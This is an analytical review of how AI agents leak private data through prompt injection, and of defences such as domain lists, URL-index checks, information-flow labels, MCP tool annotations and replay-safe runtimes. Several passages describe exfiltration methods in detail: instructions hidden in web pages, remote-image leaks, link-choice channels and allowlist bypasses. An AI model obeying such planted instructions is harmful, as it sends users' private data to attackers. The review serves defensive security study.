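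### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The agent in the invoice task has all three, though it only reads. The mailbox and ledger contain private data, the mailbox and the web bring in text that strangers wrote, and the fetch tool can send data out. Removing the agent's ability to make payments would protect the company's money but leave all three in place.

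A search tool can also send private data out. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), researchers hid instructions in a blog post, and a test agent sent internal company data to their server through its web search tool. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a similar weakness in the Notion workspace app in September 2025. Its search tool accepted URLs as well as search words, so instructions hidden in a PDF could make it contact an attacker's site. A tool that accepts only words is harder to exploit this way, because the words go to the search company rather than to a site the attacker chooses.

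Sometimes the user unknowingly completes the leak. In a May 2026 case that Willison also describes, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. If planted instructions made it include a remote image in the message, the user's mail program sent the data out when it loaded the image, as happens with a tracking pixel.

### Measuring leaks by network traffic

Many tests of prompt injection examine what the model writes, but Lan and colleagues counted the requests that reached a server they had set up to collect stolen data. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with a made-up secret in its context, and the user always asked it to summarise a web page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained instructions to send the secret, either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects. The researchers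 ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), the agent sent at least one request to the collecting server. In 95% of the successful attacks its final answer looked harmless, so an employee who checked only that answer would almost always have missed the leak. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, which is good evidence that the planted text caused the requests.

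Splitting the secret makes it harder for a filter to recognise, but also gives the model more steps to get wrong. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when told to split it. The paper's more detailed figures on split secrets should be read with caution, because they show sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of runs but in the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible under the paper's own definition.

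The researchers then tested defences on the version with instructions in the page body, using 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the warning and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
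| Blocking suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Blocking addresses with words like "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Blocking random-looking text in addresses | 0% | 0% |

The result for the list of allowed domains is the easiest to interpret. The agent tried to send the secret every time, and every attempt failed because the check did not depend on the model's judgement. The test was easy, though, since the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list. The last two rows are puzzling, because those filters check requests the model has already written and shouldn't affect how often it tries to send the secret. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it would detect the monitoring.

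Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the model's context, and the agent had minimal instructions. They argue that larger models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only this model.

### Tests on deployed products

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, measured how often planted text could divert ChatGPT from summarising a page. An older technique worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%), and their new one worked in 121 of 168 (72%). They then tried a complete leak with an invented user whose birthday was in ChatGPT's memory. Their server logged three requests within five seconds, the last with the birthday in its URL.

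The 72% figure is the success rate for diverting the chatbot, not for stealing data. To leak data, the attack also had to overcome the model's refusal to send personal information. Yang and colleagues showed that the full leak can work but didn't measure how often. They tested only in Korean and designed the page around a user request they knew in advance.

Other tests found much stronger resistance. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), researchers tried to make models disclose a secret they had been told to protect. A model accessed through an API, without the ChatGPT product around it, leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials, but the ChatGPT product didn't leak it in any of 48 valid trials. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say what made the difference. Zero leaks in 48 trials is consistent with a true leak rate as high as about 6%.

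In the same month, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. According to Willison, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when it ran on any of three recent models in auto mode, which approves or blocks actions without asking the user each time. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He has long argued that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work.

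### How much there is to leak

The less private data an agent reads, the less an attacker can get from its context. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents read more than they need when nobody is attacking them. It used 1,182 tasks with invented records and defined the minimum data each task required. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also contains a national identity number and home address.

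All ten agents sometimes collected personal data beyond the minimum. The rate ranged from 6.8% of tasks for the smallest Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also gave five of the agents an instruction to avoid unnecessary data:

| Model | Tasks completed | Read too much | Read too much after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
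| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |

Agents that completed more tasks generally read more than they needed, but this seems avoidable. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7% against 86.5%) but read unnecessary data less than half as often. These rates probably don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to offer unnecessary data.

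The instruction left more than half of the problem in place for every agent, so Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what the tools can return. The accounts department could give its agent a ledger tool that shows only payments to one named supplier. Planted instructions could not make that tool return the whole ledger at once, though they could make the agent look up other suppliers one at a time unless the runtime fixes the name. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs, and the agent may be unable to answer an unusual question.

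### Why a list of trusted sites falls short

OpenAI gives two reasons why restricting an agent to well-known websites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A strict list also blocks many harmless sites, and frequent warnings teach people to click through them without thinking.

Even a site that belongs on the list may let an attacker collect data. In January 2026, the security firm Prompt Armor found a way around the list in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, according to Willison. The list included Anthropic's own API, so planted instructions could make the agent upload the user's files through it to the attacker's account. In a 2025 case involving Salesforce, a domain on the list had expired, and researchers registered it.

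### Checking the exact address

OpenAI's agents automatically load only URLs that are already in a public index, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge whether a site is trustworthy. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations, so the URLs it records are much less likely to contain a particular user's data. If planted instructions make an agent put the user's birthday in a new URL, that URL won't be in the index, and the agent won't load it automatically.

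The check also holds back harmless pages that aren't in the index, such as the printing firm's personal invoice link, so an employee will have to approve the page that the agent most needs. That approval may provide little protection. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary permission prompts of a programming session. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. A rare and specific warning about a link might work better, but some of these warnings will concern normal pages, like the invoice.

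OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself, not that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An agent could still open an approved page, treat false bank details on it as correct and pass them on to the accounts department.

The agent's choice among public addresses can also reveal private information, as it did when Liang and colleagues offered agents links on different subjects. If an attacker has 32 pages in the index and can influence which one the agent opens, each visit can carry up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Four visits could send a six-digit code, while a page of text would take hundreds. The check therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets. Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, suggests storing pages for a few minutes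 or refusing to open the same URL twice in a session, which would make this kind of leak harder.

Anthropic uses a similar rule for Claude's web fetch tool, which may open only URLs that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. The rule once also allowed links on pages the fetch tool had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the series of links Claude chose to open. Anthropic has since removed the exception, which makes the tool safer but prevents it from following a useful link on a page unless the user or the search tool also supplies that link.

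A check also protects only the parts of a product that use it. Embrace The Red found that earlier protections were missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, and warns that not every developer at a company may know to apply them. Yang and colleagues' log shows the birthday leaving ChatGPT on 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI described its check. Their study doesn't discuss the check, which may not have covered the route they used, or the tester may have approved a warning.

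OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, goes further by limiting the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. According to Willison, planted instructions can still affect the chatbot's answers in this mode. OpenAI's security chief said the mode gives up some functions and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison concludes that the default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

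### Tracking private data up to the point of sending

Address checks look at where a request is going, while information-flow control also tracks which data could have influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that uses this approach. Every piece of data carries a confidentiality label, which says who may read it, and an integrity label, which says whether its source is trusted. Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy to decide whether the call may run.

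When the model combines several sources, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that reads one email shared between Alex and Priya and another between Alex and Marco. A reply based on both may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without approval. This prevents both accidental and deliberate leaks, because the policy applies regardless of why the model wrote the text.

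In the invoice task, reading the mailbox makes the agent's context private, and the supplier's email makes it untrusted. Anything the agent writes afterwards, including a web search for the printing firm, inherits both labels. Microsoft suggests letting read-only tools run freely if they stay within a closed system, but letting those that reach the open internet run only if everything in the request is public. The software would block the search under this policy, even though the firm's name is hardly a secret. The policy also depends on each tool's self-description being accurate.

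Costa and colleagues reduce such interruptions by hiding some results from the main model. FIDES stores an email as a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. If the main model needs to know something about the email, it can ask a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer to "Is this invoice overdue?" carries at most one bit, so instructions planted in the email can do little more than change the answer. The search for the printing firm is harder to protect, because a company name is free text. The department could have the second model choose from a list of known suppliers, but that wouldn't work for a new one.

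The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but every design they tested let some through without them. When the policies were on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. With the policy checks off, the hiding mechanism reduced performance by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

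FIDES offers much less protection when the information lies in which permitted request the agent makes, as Liang and colleagues found in their tests.

The labels also have to be right. In its work with GitHub, Microsoft labels files from private code repositories as trusted. If a developer copies a stranger's text into one of those files, any instructions planted in the text are labeled trusted too. To add a tool server to Microsoft's prototype, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft now offers FIDES as part of its Agent Framework for developers. Support in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool is still experimental and covers only some of the tools on GitHub's own server.

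## Can a tool's read-only label be trusted?

A runtime that lets read-only tools run freely often has to rely on the supplier to identify them. In MCP, suppliers can describe a tool's behaviour with tool annotations, which are optional fields in the tool's definition.

### The four hints

MCP has had annotations since its March 2025 revision. Apart from a display title, there are four, and each is either true or false. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains them and gives the value that a client, the part of the runtime that talks to tool servers, should assume when the supplier leaves one out:

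| Annotation | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, not a closed set of data | True |

The defaults treat a tool without annotations as potentially harmful. Suppose the printing firm offers its customers a "get_invoice" tool. If the firm's developer forgets the annotations, the accounts department's agent may ask for approval it doesn't need. If he wrongly sets readOnlyHint to true, the agent may skip approval it does need. The defaults protect users only when annotations are missing, not when they are wrong. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

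### What clients do with the hints

Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically but show a warning before running a destructive one. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent, uses the hints in its approval decisions. In the GitHub discussion *MCP plugin*, a developer reports that claude.ai does the same and also lists read-only tools separately from tools that modify data. This is a user's observation and does not come from Anthropic's documentation.

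Other uses were rare in March 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol post, no client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on. The post suggests that clients could retry a failed call if idempotentHint is true. A runtime could also use the read-only label to decide which tools to run in parallel, though the post doesn't mention this.

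### A policy that depends on the label

An administrator can also block tools that aren't labelled read-only. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives an example of a deny policy, which blocks certain requests for everyone in a project, folder or organisation. When an agent calls a tool, the policy checks the tool.isReadOnly attribute, and the call fails with an error if the attribute is false or missing. The policy also covers tools that a supplier adds later, which an agent may start using before anyone has reviewed them.

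Google's permission system accepts the read-only label only in rules that deny access, so the label cannot grant an agent access. If the accounts department gives its agent an account that can only read the ledger, a falsely labelled tool should still be unable to change it. But a rule that blocks tools without the label would let through a truthfully labelled query that scans the whole ledger and costs $12. It would also give suppliers a reason to label their tools read-only so that they keep working.

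### When a true label is not enough

A read-only label can be false, and even an accurate one doesn't rule out important side effects. For example, if an agent searches the web for "small claims court fee £4,200", the search company learns about the dispute. The tool's supplier can still honestly set readOnlyHint to true, because the search modifies nothing.

The openWorldHint label comes closest to covering disclosure, because it shows that a tool deals with outside parties. However, the Model Context Protocol post recommends using it mainly to check returned data for untrusted content. Its single value also has to cover both receiving data from outside and sending data there. Suppliers may also disagree about what counts as outside. For example, a ledger on another machine in the company's network is outside the agent's computer but inside the company.

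The table applies the two hints to some possible side effects of nominally read-only tools:

| What else the tool does | Can readOnlyHint honestly be true? | Does openWorldHint help? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an invoice as "viewed" | No | It doesn't reveal the change |
| Emails a clerk that the customer has opened the invoice | Arguably | It shows that an outside party is involved, but not the email |
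| Sends the agent's search words to a search company | Yes | It shows where the tool reaches, but not what it sends |
| Charges for each terabyte scanned | Yes | No |
| Reads passwords from a local file | Yes | No, it can honestly be false |

Vaughan points out the problem in the last row. The annotations don't show whether a tool reads private data, so a client can't tell from them that a later call might disclose it.

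A general tool for fetching web pages is especially hard to label. It might open a price list on one call and use up a one-time sign-in link on the next. The tool's supplier doesn't know which URLs an agent will request or what the servers behind them will do, but has to choose a single label that covers every call.

### How often descriptions leave out side effects

No large study has directly compared readOnlyHint values with the tools' code, but two studies have compared written descriptions with code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They counted a tool as inconsistent if either of these was true:

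- The functions it claimed differed from the functions in its code.
- Its code had effects that the description didn't disclose, or in their notation Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

A description fails the second condition if it leaves out a real effect, but not if it warns of an effect that never happens.

Their program collected each tool's code, including the functions it called up to three levels down. It then gave the code and the tool's description to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two prompts, one asking whether they were consistent and the other whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, a third prompt settled the question. On real tools, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent.

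Overall, 9.93% of the tools were inconsistent, but most of these did not have hidden side effects as their main problem:

| Group | Tools | Share of all 19,200 |
|---|---|---|
| No description at all | 2,170 | 11.3% |
| Inconsistent | 1,907 | 9.9% |
| Of these, mainly claimed functions that didn't exist | About 675 | 3.5% |
| Of these, mainly had undeclared side effects | About 473 | 2.5% |

In the largest group, the descriptions overstated what the tools could do. One example in the study's taxonomy is a tool described as searching local and cloud files that searches only local ones. This may make an agent fail at its task, but it has no hidden effect on anyone.

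The last group covers lasting changes to data or settings, sending sensitive data outside, and heavy use of resources. The 2.5% figure is a rough guide to how common such effects are. It could be too low, because Shi and colleagues classified each tool by its main problem, and a tool that also had an undeclared side effect might appear in another group. But it also includes tools that openly write data and have further, undeclared effects. One is described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions. The share among nominally read-only tools could therefore be higher or lower.

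One tool is described as converting a local PDF into text, but it uploads the PDF to an outside service. If the accounts department's agent used it to read the printing firm's invoice, that service would receive the whole document. Another is described as a safe way to query a salary database, but it runs any SQL command it receives and saves the changes, so an agent could use it to delete records.

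The detector seems fairly accurate. The researchers checked 400 of its results by hand, half of which it had called inconsistent. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed cases, for a precision of 96% and a recall of 97.5%. But the 97.5% overstates recall on the full set, where consistent tools are much more common than in this sample. If 5 in every 200 tools it calls consistent are actually inconsistent, it missed about 380, and its recall is nearer 83%. About 13% of the tools with descriptions would then be inconsistent, instead of the 11.2% it found. This estimate depends on only five errors, so the real number could be quite different.

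The 8% of servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60% of the cases. A company that finds several inconsistent tools on one server therefore has good reason to examine that server's other tools.

### Functions missing from the documentation

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 10,240 servers a few months earlier. They used language models to list the functions in each server's code and in its documentation, then measured what share of the functions in the code also appeared in the documentation. The documentation covered less than 80% of the functions in about 13% of the servers, and less than 40% in 314 servers.

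Li and colleagues ignored functions that the documentation claimed but the code lacked. Their figure therefore measures hidden behaviour more closely than the 9.93% does, but it also counts harmless omissions, such as an undocumented internal helper function. They compared the code with README files and similar documents, which an agent may never see. They also reported no test of the detector's accuracy. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method and ran it on their own 197 confirmed cases, it found 90. That test was somewhat unfair, because many of the 197 were of the kind Li's team chose to ignore.

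One server's documentation came close to a false read-only label. It described the server's GitHub access as read-only, but the code contained an updateUser function that could change user information. The documentation of another server, for a stock-trading service, didn't mention its functions for submitting and cancelling orders.

Popular servers more often left many of their functions undocumented. Among the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, 25% had documentation that covered less than 80% of their functions, compared with 14% of servers with fewer than ten stars. This may be because larger projects have more functions to document. Only two of the 105 had documentation that covered less than 40%.

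### Labels that go out of date

A read-only label may be accurate when someone approves a tool and wrong a week later. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry, a directory from which clients can install servers by name. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version.

Just over half of those 8,900 servers changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

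These figures don't show how often the tools themselves changed, because the registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. If a supplier switches readOnlyHint from false to true, or leaves it true and adds a write to the code, the registry has no record of the change. The 40.6% also includes every rewritten description, so some of the changes may only be spelling corrections.

More worryingly, in 370 cases (4.2%) a server kept its name but moved to a different host. MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server of such a move. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine. But if the printing firm's server moved, the accounts department's agent could start sending requests to a company that nobody there had approved, and the registry would not show whether that company was a new hosting provider or a thief.

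Kraishan recommends that clients save the server's address and a fingerprint of the software package at installation, and warn the user if either changes. This should detect a move to another host or a replaced package, but it can't detect changes a supplier makes to the code on its own remote server, because the address stays the same and the client never receives the code.

Few of the problems these studies found require a dishonest supplier. A label can be wrong simply because someone forgot to update it or documented the tool carelessly. Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions to the model in tool descriptions and found none, though the search used fixed patterns and could miss disguised instructions.

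### Is an untrusted hint any use?

MCP's designers disagreed about this from the start. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

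The final version was a compromise. It calls every annotation a hint, tells clients not to trust hints unless they trust the server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The protocol's Java documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position. It says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

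The case for the hints is strongest when one company runs both the client and the server. Its accounts department, for example, can check that its own ledger tool is read-only, set the hint, and let its agent act on it. The Model Context Protocol post says that even imperfect hints can be useful to a program that combines them with other evidence. Such a program could block open-world tools once the agent has read private data, which would prevent Willison's lethal trifecta.

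A client can also reasonably act on a hint that makes it more careful. If an unknown server labels a tool destructive, the client loses little by believing the label and asking the user. If the same server labels a tool read-only, believing the label removes a check. A client could accept destructive labels from any server but read-only labels only from servers it has reason to trust.

However, clients rarely make such distinctions. The post says that most treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it. An employee who installs the printing firm's server to download invoices has therefore unknowingly agreed to trust all its labels. The post warns that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete files. Where a company needs a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to certain files and connections.

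### Checking the code instead

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) proposes working out a tool's effects from its code. A program, not a language model, looks for every place where the code can write a file or use the network, and produces a summary for the client. In the paper's example, a file-writing tool also reports the size of each file to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. The summary would list a network connection, so a client that forbids network access would refuse the call.

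Because the summary has to cover everything the tool might do, relying on it alone is too cautious. A tool that can write to any folder looks dangerous even when the agent asks it to write to a harmless one. In this design, the tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual folder or address during the call.

They tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with one version that should run and one that should not. The analysis alone stopped all three bad versions, but also stopped one good one. With the sandboxes added, the prototype handled all six correctly. The test was small, the researchers chose the scenarios themselves, and the prototype works only with tools written in Rust, which is easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript.

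The method also needs the supplier's cooperation. For a remote tool, the client needs proof that the server is running the same code that the program analysed. The prototype limits web access by domain, so it can't distinguish a request that reads a social media post from one that publishes a post on the same site. It would also let an agent's search query through if the policy allowed the search company's domain.

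### Proposals for new labels

Several groups have proposed adding to MCP's four hints. The main proposal on trust and sensitivity, SEP-1913, comes from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. It would label the results of tool calls as well as the tools (MCP Blog, 2026). Once an agent had received sensitive data, its session would stay marked as sensitive, much as labels build up in FIDES. Trial code for the proposal by kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a server declare where a tool's inputs and outputs go, which a client would need to know to detect a disclosure.

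MCP Blog also describes a possible egressHint for tools that can send data out of the system, which would separate the two meanings of openWorldHint. Its examples are sending email, uploading files and publishing content. A web search also sends data out, so the new hint would help with query leakage only if suppliers applied it to searches. Another possible hint, reversibleHint, would separate reversible changes, such as moving a file to the trash, from permanent ones.

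Another proposal, SEP-1862, would let the client request a label from the server for a specific call before making it. The server could then label a file tool read-only when the call lists files and destructive when it deletes them. This would help with tools whose effects depend on the arguments, as long as the server can determine those effects. A general fetch tool would still have no information about whether the printing firm's link works only once.

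None of these proposals was part of the protocol in July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets out the work of a group formed to study them, listed SEP-1913, SEP-1862 and two others as drafts. A draft has a sponsor, but the protocol's core maintainers have not yet formally reviewed it. The group can only make recommendations, and it has not decided whether labels should be able to change between calls.

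## What happens when reads are retried, replayed or sent ahead of need?

A runtime often sends the same read more than once, or sends a read whose result the agent never uses. Each extra request can have the same hidden effects as the original.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

When a request times out, the runtime gets the same error whether the request never reached the server, the server acted on it but the response was lost, or the server is still working on it.

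Suppose an agent makes 1,000 reads, each of which alerts somebody or changes something on the server. In 2% of them, the server acts but the answer doesn't arrive in time, and the runtime retries each of those once:

1,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20 duplicated effects

Reads that fail before reaching the server add nothing to this total, because the retry is then the first request to have an effect. The total also assumes that timeouts occur at random, which is optimistic. Suppose the printing firm's billing site takes 12 seconds to produce an invoice, and the agent's HTTP library makes three attempts, giving up on each after 10 seconds. The runtime treats this as one failed call and runs it again, up to three times in all. The billing site receives 3 × 3 = 9 requests and may alert its clerk nine times, while the agent reports that the invoice is unavailable.

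A retry can also get a different answer from the one that went missing:

| Read that timed out | What the first attempt did | What the retry brings |
|---|---|---|
| Personal invoice link | Alerted the firm's clerk | The invoice and a second alert |
| One-time sign-in link | Used up the link | An error |
| Page with a price | Charged the agent's operator | The page and perhaps a second charge |
| Message queue | Hid the invoices it returned | The remaining invoices, or none |
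| Web search | Gave the search company the query | The results and a second record of the same words |

The web search is nearly harmless to retry, since the search company learns little from receiving the same words twice.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action after such failures, running nine models through 25,930 trials on simulated services that kept a hidden record of every effect. The study covers writes, such as charges and posts, but the uncertainty after a timeout is the same for reads. When the server had acted and only its reply was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated the write in 0.5% of trials, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they duplicated the write in 56% of trials. When the network delivered the request twice, the duplication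 rate was 74%.

Li also proves that checking cannot solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Until a late request arrives, every check gives the same result as if the request were lost. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost will therefore do the job twice when a request is late enough.

An agent that retries a read usually can't check whether the first attempt had a side effect. It can look for a payment in the ledger, but it can't find out from the billing site whether the clerk has already received an alert. The model may not even know about the retry, since client software often handles retries itself. In Li's tests, automatic retries of this kind cut the share of trials in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

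### Keys for repeated requests

Many payment services solve the problem with an idempotency key, a unique code that the client attaches to a request and resends with every retry. The server acts once for each key and returns the original answer to later copies. When Li offered a key on every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and agents used the keys in 98% of trials.

A billing site could accept keys on reads too, and send the invoice again without alerting the clerk a second time. But the site's developer has to build this, and has little reason to if they think of the call as a plain read.

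Choosing the key is also harder for reads. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action type, the request content and the time period of the call. An agent that checks the ledger before and after a payment sends two identical requests but needs a fresh answer to the second. If the period is too long, the second check returns the ledger as it was before the payment. If it is too short, a retry may fall into the next period and count as a new request.

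### Starting again from a checkpoint

A retry repeats one call, but restoring a checkpoint can repeat every call the agent has made since saving it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how 12 agent systems save and restore their work. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, divides a task into steps and saves a checkpoint after each one. When it restores a checkpoint, it runs the later steps again, including their model calls and tool calls. If a developer puts all four reads of the invoice task into one step and the machine crashes during the ledger query, the agent will search the mailbox, open the invoice and search the web a second time.

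The repeated calls may also differ from the originals. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their reference numbers. All 10 trials in which they restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, because the model generated a new reference number after each restore and the bank accepted the transfer as new. None of the 10 trials without a restore produced a duplicate. Rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even when developers set it to always give its most likely output.

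The team didn't test searches, but a restored agent would probably reword those too. It might search for "customer approved proof wrong colour" before the crash and "printer refuses refund £4,200 brochures" after it. The second search won't match the first in a cache, so the search company receives two descriptions of the dispute instead of one.

A read can also change what a repeated write does. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Cline, a programming agent, and a mail service they had built for the test:

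1. The agent selects a test mailbox and prepares a rule that forwards its mail. Cline saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent creates the rule in the test mailbox, as the user intended.
3. The agent selects the user's real mailbox for a read-only check. This changes nothing in the mailbox, but the mail service now treats it as the active one.
4. The check fails, and the user restores the agent's task history from the checkpoint.
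5. The agent creates the rule again, and the service applies it to the real mailbox.

In this demonstration, an attacker ran the checking service and made it fail at the right moment. The demonstration therefore shows that the sequence is possible, not how often it would happen by accident. But every part of the sequence behaved as designed, including the restore.

### Reusing the first answer

A runtime can avoid repeating a read by saving the answer when it arrives and giving the saved copy to the restored agent. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a family of recovery methods that work this way. These methods assume that a program behaves identically between unpredictable events, such as incoming messages, so a system that records those events in order can rebuild the lost state. An agent's model output is also unpredictable, so the runtime has to record it along with the tools' answers.

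*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a runtime that does both. It stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole request, and each tool answer under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. When the restored agent repeats an earlier request, the runtime returns the stored answer. *AgentRewind* (2026) also returns recorded results without calling the tool again. After a crash in the reprint dispute, such a runtime would reproduce the agent's original search and answer it from the log, so the search company would receive nothing new.

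Four conditions have to hold for this to work, according to *Repair or Resample?* (2026):

- The task, code and settings are the same as before.
- The agent system's internal steps always give the same result from the same starting point.
- The runtime has recorded every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the outcome.
- Before returning a stored answer, the runtime checks both the content of the request and its position in the sequence.

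Position matters because two calls, like the ledger checks, can have the same content but different answers. If a call is missing from the record, the replay can differ from the original run. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, gives the example of a command that depends on the network, and treats any outcome that depends on such a difference as unverified.

A correct recording can still mislead the agent once it is out of date. Suppose the agent finds at 9:00 that an invoice is unpaid, the machine crashes, and a colleague pays the invoice at 9:30. When the agent restarts at 10:00, the recording still shows the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. In the systems they reviewed, Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for rechecking outside facts after a restore. A runtime could rebuild the agent's state from the recorded answers and then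 repeat only the reads that the next action depends on. In this example, it would query the ledger again but not the billing site.

A runtime can also give a stored answer to the wrong agent. *TRAP* (2026) reproduces three routes by which a result from one task could reach another: a recovery store, a message queue, and a saved session or cache. If the accounts department runs one copy of its agent for the printing firm and another for the landlord, the printing firm's copy could receive the landlord's invoice. The three routes are controlled imitations, so they don't show that any particular product has this flaw.

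Recordings also copy whatever the agent has read. *Chronicle* (2026), which replays agents' work to test new versions of the agents, removes sensitive values before saving anything. That suits testing, but a recovery log may have to keep those values. If the runtime has removed the printing firm's bank details from the saved invoice, a restored agent can't check them without opening the link again.

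Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that records calls whose effects can't be undone. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. If the new call means the same as a recorded one, even in different words, the program returns the recorded answer. They tested the problem but have not evaluated this solution, and they expect the small model to make some mistakes. The program would also protect only reads that someone had marked as irreversible, and a read-only label suggests that a call has no irreversible effects.

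Recording answers does not help if the runtime crashes after the server has acted but before saving the answer. The runtime can at least log each request before sending it, so that after a restart it can identify which reads may already have happened.

### Why runtimes read ahead

Retries and replays repeat a read that the agent needed, while speculative calls are reads it might need, sent early to save time. Voice assistants are the clearest case for speculative calls, because a conversation feels slow if a reply takes more than about a second, and an agent that has to reason and call several tools can take many times as long.

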